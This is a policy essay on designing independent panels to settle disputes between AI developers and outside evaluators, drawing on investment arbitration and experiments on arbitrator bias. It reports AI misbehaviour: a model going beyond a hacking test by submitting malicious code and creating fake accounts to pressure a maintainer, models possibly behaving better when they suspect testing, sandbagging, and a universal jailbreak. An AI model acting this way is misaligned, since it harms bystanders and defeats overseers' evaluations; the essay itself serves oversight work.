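# Designing impartial adjudicators for disputes between AI developers and evaluators

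## How findings of dangerous capability are made, and how investment arbitration works

A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion about whether an AI model can give serious help with harm such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that train and release models, make these findings from their own tests. Evaluators, which are outside organisations, private or governmental, test many of the same models and make their own findings. A finding can require the developer to add safeguards or delay a release, but few rules specify who decides when the developer and evaluator reach opposite findings.

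A panel independent of both sides could decide such disputes. There is little experience with such panels for AI, so most of the evidence on how to design one must come from other fields. Investment arbitration is an unusually rich source. In investment arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against a state before a temporary tribunal. The tribunal usually has three members, and each side picks one of them.

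### From threat model to finding

Testing starts with a threat model, which sets out who might do harm with the model's help, by what route, and at which point the model would make the difference. A biological threat model might concern a student with no laboratory experience or a well-funded state programme. The rest of the testing depends on this choice, because a model that teaches the student a great deal may teach the state programme nothing. The choice is also hard for outsiders to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. Two organisations can therefore report opposite findings when they have tested for different attackers.

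Evaluators must then turn the threat model into a set of test tasks. Having a model help make a pathogen would be unsafe, so they use stand-ins such as written questions about laboratory work, exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers, and trials comparing people who use the model with people who do not. Specialists ask whether each task measures the ability it is meant to measure (construct validity) and whether it resembles real use (ecological validity). Experts can reasonably disagree about both. The tasks may also have appeared in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

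Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Small choices in elicitation can change results a lot. If a model solves a given task one time in ten, a tester who allows a single attempt should expect a success rate of 10 per cent. A tester who allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, should expect 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the threat model. The higher figure is relevant if an attacker can try ten times and tell a working exploit from a broken one, but not if the attacker gets only one chance.

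Refusals can also be mistaken for inability, because developers train their released models to decline dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues argue that establishing an upper bound on risk depends on testing versions of the system without its safeguards, which the developer has to supply if the model is closed. They also warn of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms to stay below a threshold, and they accept that an audit lasting a few weeks cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. So although one genuine success shows that a model can do a task, a run of failures shows only that these testers did not get it to do the task with the tools and time they had.

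Someone must then turn the transcripts into a score. In a break-in exercise, the model either gets into the computer or does not, but an expert must grade a written plan for growing a virus, and experts disagree about how serious a missing step is. Chance also affects the score. A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 74 per cent.

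The last step is to compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a law or the developer's own policy, called a safety framework, requires extra safeguards. The thresholds in these frameworks are mostly verbal, such as "significant help to a person with basic training", so somebody has to decide which score counts as "significant". Legislation seldom specifies this because existing rules, as Brundage and colleagues describe them, generally require companies to have some kind of safety policy but contain few substantive standards. The developer has therefore usually written the threshold, run the test and judged the result, and an outside evaluator who disagrees may dispute any of the five steps.

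### Who tests, who pays and who holds the model

Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a standard, a law or the developer's own policy, while evaluators test the model. One organisation may do both. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has also reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Within government, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation act as evaluators by testing models before release, while regulators write and enforce the rules.

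The developer holds the model, however the work is divided. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, so they could send the model text and read its replies but could not inspect its internal workings. Those with more access worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

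Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define this problem more precisely by separating the authority to design a test from control over what it runs on (computing power, data, funding and the model). In twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who had authority over the design but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. The sample is small and the coding relies on documents, but the pattern is hardly unique to Africa. They saw a similar division of work in three joint testing exercises among government institutes from mostly high-income countries, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. If a developer can withdraw an evaluator's access, the evaluator may be unable to repeat its own test when the developer disputes the result.

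Evaluators get money from several sources, including the developers. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit, lasting between several weeks and a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. They estimate that continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. Even when a contract rules out payment by result, an auditor may suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding.

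Philanthropic funding removes that dependence but may bring other ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned in part with existential risks. He also points to overlapping boards and to staff who once worked for developers. These connections suggest that the field is small and interconnected, so it may be hard to find panel members with no ties to either side. They do not show that any test result was wrong.

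### Outside assessment in December 2026

The main American arrangement is voluntary. At the end of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that "morally binding" was President Trump's phrase and that the White House had announced no mechanism for enforcing the plan.

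The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day they will announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published commitments names a person or body to rule on a disagreement between a company and its auditor.

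Two of the signatories had already given outsiders access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators will see the material and share reasoned conclusions. The arrangement makes sense given these limits, but when METR and Anthropic disagree, everyone else will have little of the underlying evidence to judge who is right.

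OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, on varying terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside the company under scoped access rules, looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Most of this work concerns models' inclinations and addresses their capabilities only indirectly.

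The pilot disappointed some observers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but made the same complaint, adding that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover oversight and dispute resolution, but they apply only to one developer and the assessors it has admitted.

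Developers' responses to adverse findings are hard to trace. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. This figure overstates inaction by an unknown amount, because a developer that fixed a problem without announcing it would be counted as not responding. The figure is better evidence that no procedure requires a developer to accept a finding, contest it or explain itself.

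### The call for arbitration in "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these one-off arrangements with regular audits based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They expect disputes, and their proposal provides for three of them.

A company may object that an auditor's request for access goes too far or costs too much. The paper calls for quick escalation and independent mediation so that the dispute does not stall the audit. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claim. A company that thinks this is unfair should be able to go to arbitration.

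Findings get a fuller procedure, in which the company sees a draft, corrects factual errors, supplies context and responds to the preliminary conclusions. Where appropriate, the final audit record includes the company's objections. Disagreements that remain go to "structured escalation pathways", for which the paper gives arbitration as an example, and the process must not significantly delay the audit. Disputes about how much of a report to make public would also go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

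The paper does not specify who the arbitrators would be, who would appoint or pay them, whether they could order a new test, or whether their ruling would bind anyone. It suggests only that its proposed oversight institution might arbitrate. That institution would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation. But the paper does not list arbitration among its functions, which are setting standards, accrediting auditors and disciplining them. An auditor might well hesitate to press a claim before a body that could revoke its accreditation, and a developer might suspect that body of defending the auditors it had accredited.

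The paper that made the proposal has more than forty authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some are on the staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be parties to such disputes, and no author lists a frontier developer as an affiliation.

### How an investment case runs

Investment arbitration already has answers to most of the questions that "Frontier AI Auditing" leaves open. It is based on more than two thousand treaties in which states promise to treat each other's investors in certain ways, for example by paying compensation for expropriated property. Most of these treaties also contain the state's advance consent to arbitration. If a government cancels a foreign company's mining licence, the company can give notice of a dispute, wait out a settlement period (commonly six months) and then file a request for arbitration.

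Next the parties form a tribunal of three. The investor appoints one arbitrator and the state appoints another. Both must judge independently, as the third member, who chairs the tribunal, must, rather than advocate for the party that appointed them. How the chair is chosen depends on the rules governing the case, and most cases use one of two sets. One is the ICSID Convention of 1965, which created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group. The other is the Arbitration Rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which date from 1976 and which parties can use without any permanent institution.

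| | ICSID Convention | UNCITRAL Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | ICSID's secretariat | None by default; parties often ask the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague |
| Usual choice of chair | The two parties agree on a person | The two party-appointed arbitrators agree on a person |
| If a seat stays empty | The president of the World Bank appoints from a roster, a list of eligible people fixed in advance | An appointing authority, an outside person or institution, makes the choice |
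| Review of the award | A new committee of three may annul it on a few narrow grounds | Courts at the legal seat of the arbitration may set it aside |
| Enforcement | Member states treat the sums awarded as a final judgment of their own courts | National courts apply the New York Convention of 1958, which lists grounds for refusal |

Once the tribunal is appointed, the two sides exchange long written submissions, with documents, witness statements and expert reports. The state often argues first that the tribunal has no jurisdiction, perhaps because the claimant does not qualify as an investor under the treaty. Each side usually hires its own expert to value the loss, and the two valuations can be very far apart. After a hearing, the arbitrators deliberate in private and decide by majority. Their ruling, called the award, gives reasons, and a member who disagrees may attach a dissent. If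 the investor wins, the usual remedy is money. The process commonly takes several years, longer than most AI models stay at the frontier.

The same features that make investment arbitration contentious also make it measurable. Well over a thousand cases are on record. ICSID publishes a register of its cases with the arbitrators' names, many awards are public, and for a large share of tribunals it is public which side appointed which member. Researchers can also easily code who won, how much the investor claimed and received, and who dissented. Because some arbitrators sit repeatedly, researchers can follow one person across many cases. Commercial arbitration between companies is mostly confidential, and litigants in ordinary courts do not pick their judges, so neither provides the same evidence of how people decide when one of the parties has appointed them. The records have gaps, since some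 awards stay private and many cases settle. A harder problem for studies of arbitrator bias is that appointments are not random, because a party naturally looks for someone who already leans its way.

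## Deciding which disputes the panel hears and what it can order

An investment tribunal can hear only the disputes its treaty covers, and a panel for AI disputes also needs limits on what it can hear. Without them, a dispute about a test score could grow into one about whether the developer should build that kind of model, which arbitrators have no authority to settle.

### The worked case

One disagreement can raise many questions, as in this invented dispute, "the worked case". A developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 cyber tasks. The developer reports that its new model solves 44. An outside evaluator, using more elicitation, reports that it solves 57. The framework does not specify how much elicitation a test should use, and the model is due for release in six weeks.

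The developer may believe that the threshold covers only what the model does in ordinary use. The two sides then disagree about what the threshold means, and more testing will not help. If both accept that extra elicitation counts, they may disagree about whether the developer tried hard enough, or whether the evaluator gave the model hints that no attacker would have. Chance may also explain part of the gap, which is a statistical question. Or the developer may accept the 57 and argue that its existing safeguards are good enough.

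| Question | Kind of question | Fit with a panel | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the threshold mean? | Interpretation | Good, if there is a written text | Does "solves" include success after extra elicitation? |
| Was the test adequate? | Fact, with expert judgement | Good, if some members are technical | Did the developer's test draw out enough of the model's ability? |
| What does the result imply? | Fact, often very uncertain | Limited | Would a model that solves 57 tasks help a real attacker? |
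| Do the safeguards suffice? | Fact about how well they work, policy about how much risk to accept | Good for the factual part only | Would the existing safeguards stop an attacker? |
| What access does the developer owe? | Interpretation | Good, if a contract or law grants access | Must the developer let the evaluator repeat its test? |
| What may the evaluator publish? | Fact about the harm from disclosure, policy about openness | Good, if the rules set a test | Can the evaluator publish the 57 before release? |

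The table leaves out whether 50 is the right number because that is a policy question for the developer or legislature that wrote the threshold. Developers sometimes change their thresholds. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A panel should therefore apply the version in force when the developer ran its test. Otherwise a developer about to lose could rewrite the threshold during the case.

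### A dispute about wording: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, the company treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the first time it had done so for any model, according to the safety report published with the release (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the High level, but had no definitive evidence that it had.

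The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the group argued a High cyber rating required special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when a model has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. But it also called its own wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

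A panel would have had to rule first on what the wording meant, and that ruling might have ended the case. The safeguards at issue concerned the model's use inside OpenAI, which the company was monitoring only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. So if the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI had already conceded much of the rest of the case.

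If OpenAI's reading was right, the panel would have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI's own hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. The outcome could therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the autonomy was absent, and a panel that put the burden on the developer might well have agreed. The panel's rules should specify who bears the burden before any case arises.

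The rules should also cover ambiguous wording. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Since developers write their own frameworks, the same approach would encourage them to write clearly, but it might also encourage them to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described California's law as requiring little more than a voluntary plan that the company follows and describes honestly, so a developer that lost on an ambiguous promise could drop it from the next version. Under a milder rule, the panel would ask how an informed reader would have understood the text when the developer published it, and would give little weight to explanations the developer first offered at release.

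The dispute has no known outcome. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and nobody appears to have published a ruling since.

### A dispute about what a result implies: Mythos 5

The disagreement between the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic would be harder to adjudicate, even though they agree on most of the facts. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models' hacking ability with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created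 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm.

To measure how common this behaviour was, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did.

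The newer Anthropic models may be better trained, or they may be better at noticing when someone is testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic was more optimistic and suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed. The two positions are compatible, although XenoSpectrum presents them as a disagreement, because training may have helped even if nobody can yet show that it did.

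The other evidence is also inconclusive. When the newer Anthropic models held back from the attack, their reasoning mostly described it as harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Better training could explain this difference, but a model that suspected a test might reason in the same way. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent with Mythos 5.1. This is a much smaller proportional drop than UK AISI found.

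Somebody would have to run an experiment to resolve this, changing how strongly a model suspects it is being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes. A panel could not settle it by reading both reports. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this effect, even for the later Mythos 5.2. A panel's rules should therefore let it find that the evidence is insufficient and name the missing experiment. The disagreement remains open, and UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

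The wording of the panel's mandate also matters. A panel with authority only over dangerous-capability findings could not have heard this dispute, because it concerns what models are inclined to do.

### Safeguards, access and publication

The GPT-5.3-Codex release also shows how disputes over safeguards mix fact with policy. Before release, UK AISI's testers spent about ten hours developing a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics. Given up to 200 tries, it worked on about 78 per cent of the prohibited requests in a test set. OpenAI acknowledged that people might find more jailbreaks after release, but judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", mainly because finding them would be hard and its monitoring could still catch the people who used them. Technical panel members could check those claims, but they could not determine from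 the test results how much remaining risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful product. If the framework or a law sets a standard, such as a minimum number of hours that a jailbreak must take to find, the panel can apply it. If not, the panel should report how well the safeguards work and let a regulator decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A panel can rule more easily on a dispute over access when a document grants that access. eWeek reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, a decision Kelly also covered in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If an evaluator tests models only with the developer's permission, it has no right to access that a panel could enforce when the developer withdraws that permission. An agreement that promises access "as reasonably needed" lets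 the panel decide what the evaluator reasonably needs.

For disputes about publication, the Mythos 5 investigation offers a model. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at both organisations could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. Panel members could read the full report and rule on each passage the developer wants to remove. The test might be whether the passage would help an attacker or reveal a genuine trade secret; embarrassment to the developer would not be a sufficient reason to remove it.

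### Who decides now

At present the developer usually decides first whether it has kept its safety commitments, and a public official may disagree later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and a court then decides. An evaluator with contrary test results can send them to the Attorney General but cannot demand an answer.

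State officials can also act without a special AI law. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were seeking answers after an experimental OpenAI model hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The states acted after the breach, which is too late for a dispute like the worked case.

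New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar pattern. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and leaves it to the Attorney General to seek penalties in court.

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more direct power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a risk. That panel is probably the closest existing body to the one discussed here,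 but it advises the regulator and does not decide disputes between developers and evaluators.

The US Congress has not settled who should decide whether to block a dangerous AI model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that gives courts a larger role. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would then have to assess disputed capability tests, perhaps within days, and might welcome a finding from a neutral technical panel.

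### Where the panel's power could come from

The fastest way to give a panel authority over disputes is by contract. When a developer and an evaluator negotiate access to a model, they can agree to send certain disputes to a panel. Courts in most countries enforce arbitration clauses in commercial contracts. The clause should list the questions the panel can hear, give the panel access to the model and the test records, and require the developer to keep the evaluator's access open until the panel rules. The last requirement matters most in practice because a developer can otherwise easily withdraw access.

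But a contract binds only the parties who sign it. The Midas Project had no contract with OpenAI, and a private ruling in OpenAI's favour would not have stopped the Attorney General from suing. Developers could also avoid the clause by choosing evaluators that do not ask for it. Governments could make this harder by buying AI only from developers that accept the panel. This would extend Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules.

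SB 53 offers an intermediate route because it requires developers to follow their published frameworks. A developer could commit in its framework to comply with the panel's rulings. Ignoring a ruling should then count as a breach of the framework, and the Attorney General could sue over it. The developer could still leave the arrangement by amending its framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

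Only a statute could subject developers to the panel's authority without their agreement, compel them to provide access, or require a regulator to give weight to the panel's findings. In the United States, such a statute should probably keep a public agency in charge, because courts have questioned laws that give private bodies regulatory power without government supervision.

In any of these arrangements, the panel needs only the power to declare whether a model has crossed a threshold, order a new test, order access to the model or the records, and require a party to correct a published claim. It does not need the power to award damages or design safeguards. In the worked case, the framework already requires the safeguards if the panel declares that the model solves at least 50 tasks.

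### Advisory, binding and presumptively binding rulings

Developers are most likely to agree to advisory rulings, which they can ignore. Experience with outside evaluations suggests that many would ignore them. Belfer Center researchers identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers and documented some policy response to 40 of them, but only one response involved binding action. A neutral panel might have more influence than a lone evaluator, but its advisory rulings would still have the least effect when a release is close and the developer has a lot of money at stake.

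A binding ruling ends the dispute, as awards usually do in investment arbitration, but it is hard to correct. That is a serious drawback when the science is unsettled and the panel has only a few weeks. A binding ruling would also give each side more reason to fight over appointments and procedure, which would slow the case.

Under a presumptively binding ruling, the developer must comply unless a regulator or court overturns the decision. British construction law has had a similar rule since the 1990s. Either party to a building contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must comply with the decision in the meantime, but they can still take the whole dispute to court or arbitration. Parliament wanted to keep money moving to contractors during long disputes, and a developer with a release date also needs a quick decision. The comparison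 is imperfect because a wrongly ordered payment can usually be returned, whereas a developer cannot easily recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Different questions call for different kinds of ruling:

- Rulings on access and on the redaction of reports should bind the parties at once, because the case may stall without them.
- Rulings on what a threshold means and whether a test was adequate should be presumptively binding. The panel is well placed to answer both, and a court can still correct a serious mistake.
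- Rulings on what a result implies for the real world, or on whether safeguards suffice when no written standard exists, should be advisory.

Every ruling should also state which version of the model it covers and which tools the model had. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and rulings should too. A finding that a model solves 44 tasks is weak evidence about the same model after another month of training.

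### Who may file

Either the developer or the evaluator should be able to start a case. In the worked case, the evaluator has the obvious reason to file, but the developer might prefer to do so itself, since a ruling that the model is below the threshold would protect it from later accusations. A regulator should also be able to refer a dispute, which would help when an evaluator has strong evidence but fears losing future access or contracts if it files.

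Whether third parties should be able to file is less obvious. Investment arbitration mostly keeps them out, although tribunals may accept written submissions from outside groups. The EU's AI Act is somewhat more open, letting companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about its developer. The strongest argument for going further is that an evaluator and a developer may both prefer to avoid a public fight. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an outside group raised a serious question using only published documents.

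But if anyone can file, a competitor could bring a weak case to delay a rival's release, and advocacy groups could use the panel to contest policies they dislike. A reasonable compromise is to let third parties file only about what published commitments mean and whether the developer has kept them. The filer would have to identify the passage, set out the public evidence and disclose who is paying for the case. The developer would have perhaps ten days to answer in writing before a single panel member decides whether the case can proceed. Filing alone would not delay a release.

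Disputes about test results would remain limited to the developer, the evaluator and the regulator, because a third party without access usually cannot add evidence. Employees are an exception because they may know that a developer left out a stronger test it had run. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, so the regulator could receive their evidence and refer the case without naming them.

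## Whether arbitrators favour the party that appointed them

Investment arbitration lets each side pick one member of the panel, and a panel for disputes between AI developers and evaluators could do the same. In the worked case, the developer and the evaluator would each appoint one member, and the two appointees would agree on a chair. Both sides get the same number of picks, but arbitration lawyers have argued for years about whether a person can judge impartially after one of the parties has chosen them.

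Hardly anyone in that debate denies that party-appointed arbitrators tend to side with the party that chose them. People mostly disagree about why arbitrators do this and how much harm it causes.

### Why past awards cannot reveal the cause

An arbitrator who would otherwise have been neutral may start to lean towards the party that appointed them, perhaps without noticing. This is called the affiliation effect. Alternatively, the party may have found someone who already agreed with it, which is called the selection effect. In 1987 the arbitration lawyer Martin Hunter described looking for a person with "maximum predisposition towards my client, but with the minimum appearance of bias".

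The two effects need different remedies. Blind appointment, in which arbitrators do not know who chose them, should reduce the affiliation effect. It would not reduce the selection effect, because a person who already leans towards investors will do so whether or not they know who picked them. To reduce that effect, the rules have to limit the parties' choice of arbitrator.

Selection and affiliation can produce the same awards. Suppose half of all arbitrators vote for the investor in 60 per cent of close cases, whoever appoints them, and the other half do so in 40 per cent. If investors appoint from the first group and states from the second, a researcher will find a gap of 20 percentage points between the two sides' appointees, all of it due to selection. Now suppose every arbitrator would vote for the investor in 50 per cent of close cases, but being appointed moves each one 10 points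 towards the appointing party. The researcher will find the same 60 and 40 per cent, but the whole gap will be due to affiliation.

In general, the gap in the awards is the sum of the two effects:

observed gap = (A − B) + (B − C)

A is how often investors' appointees vote for the investor, B is how often those same appointees would have voted for the investor if the state had appointed them, and C is how often states' appointees vote for the investor. A − B is the affiliation effect and B − C is the selection effect. Researchers can estimate A and C from past awards, but they cannot observe B, because no arbitrator decides the same case once as the investor's appointee and again as the state's.

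Some arbitrators have been appointed by investors in some cases and by states in others, so researchers could compare their votes in the two roles. This would control for any fixed leaning towards investors or states. But a party that has read an arbitrator's earlier rulings will appoint her when her views suit its case, so her votes could differ between the two roles even if she felt no loyalty to whoever appointed her.

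Cases that reach an award are also an unusual group, because investors choose which claims to bring and both sides choose which to settle. Puig and Strezhnev argue in *The David Effect and ISDS* that these choices make it nearly impossible to tell from outcomes alone whether the system favours investors or states. They mention two earlier studies of whether a state's wealth affects its chance of winning. Schultz and Dupont found that richer states did better against investors from poorer countries, while Franck found, with minor exceptions, no statistically significant relationship between a state's development and investors' success.

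### Assigning the appointing party at random

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They gave arbitrators an imaginary case and randomly varied what each was told about who had made the appointment. Because the groups were formed by chance rather than by a party's choice, they should have had similar views to begin with, so any difference between their answers beyond chance must come from what they were told about the appointment.

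The experiment is one of several that Puig and Strezhnev reported in two related papers, which share a data release, *Replication Data for* (2017). They recruited participants by email in the autumn of 2015, using addresses from the public lists of arbitral institutions. One of the hypothetical cases was governed by ICSID's 2006 rules. In it, a foreign company that had contracted with a government agency for an infrastructure project accused the state of treating it unfairly and expropriating its investment. Participants were told that they sat on the tribunal, which had already decided who won, and that each side wanted the other to pay the full costs of the case, including legal fees. The lawyers on both sides had behaved well, which removed an obvious reason for penalising one side.

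Participants then said how they would divide the costs. Puig and Strezhnev asked about costs instead of who should win for two reasons. A description detailed enough to decide the case would have been far too long for busy people to read, and arbitrators given a clear legal question might all have answered alike. ICSID's rules left the division of costs to the tribunal's discretion, with little precedent, so bias could affect the answers. Legal costs are also large relative to awards. The median claimant in an investment case spends about $3.1 million on them, while the median award is $10.5 million.

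In Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Puig reported the main result of an experiment with 266 participants. Those who believed that one party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay than those with a blind appointment. If the two groups were about the same size, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an affiliation effect exists, but its estimate of the effect's size is imprecise.

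It is also uncertain how far the result applies to real tribunals. Puig acknowledges that the experiment could not measure how one arbitrator's bias affects a group's decision. The effect should be smaller in a real case, because two colleagues would question a member who wanted to shift the costs, and the tribunal would have to give reasons. But the participants had received no fee, had never met the party that supposedly appointed them and could not hope for another appointment from it. One sentence in a survey changed their answers, and a real appointment might create a much stronger attachment.

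The participants may not be typical either. Puig and Strezhnev sent 28,832 emails, many of them to dead addresses, and fewer than 1 per cent led to a completed survey. Only about 16 per cent of those surveyed had been arbitrators in investor-state cases, although a large majority had been in commercial ones. Puig and Strezhnev reply, correctly, that a low response rate distorts the result only if the people who ignored the email would have reacted differently to the appointment, but nobody knows whether they would have.

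### Sympathy for the weaker party

The second paper used the same method to test whether arbitrators sympathise with the weaker side. It covers 257 arbitrators and probably draws on many of the same people, so its results are not independent confirmation of the first. Puig and Strezhnev randomly varied whether the investor came from a high-income or a middle-income country, and whether the state was a middle-income or a low-income one. They also varied the outcome. In some versions the state had expropriated the investment, and in others it won because it had done nothing wrong, because the tribunal had no jurisdiction or because the claim plainly had no legal merit.

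When the winner was the poorer of the two possible types, arbitrators were 14.5 percentage points more likely to order the loser to pay some or all of its costs (95 per cent interval about 3 to 26). When the loser was the poorer type, the study found no statistically significant effect. Participants also considered a commercial dispute in which the winning claimant was either a Fortune 500 company or a small local firm in an emerging economy. Of the 245 who completed it, those who read about the small firm were 18 points more likely to award the claimant costs (interval about 6 to 30).

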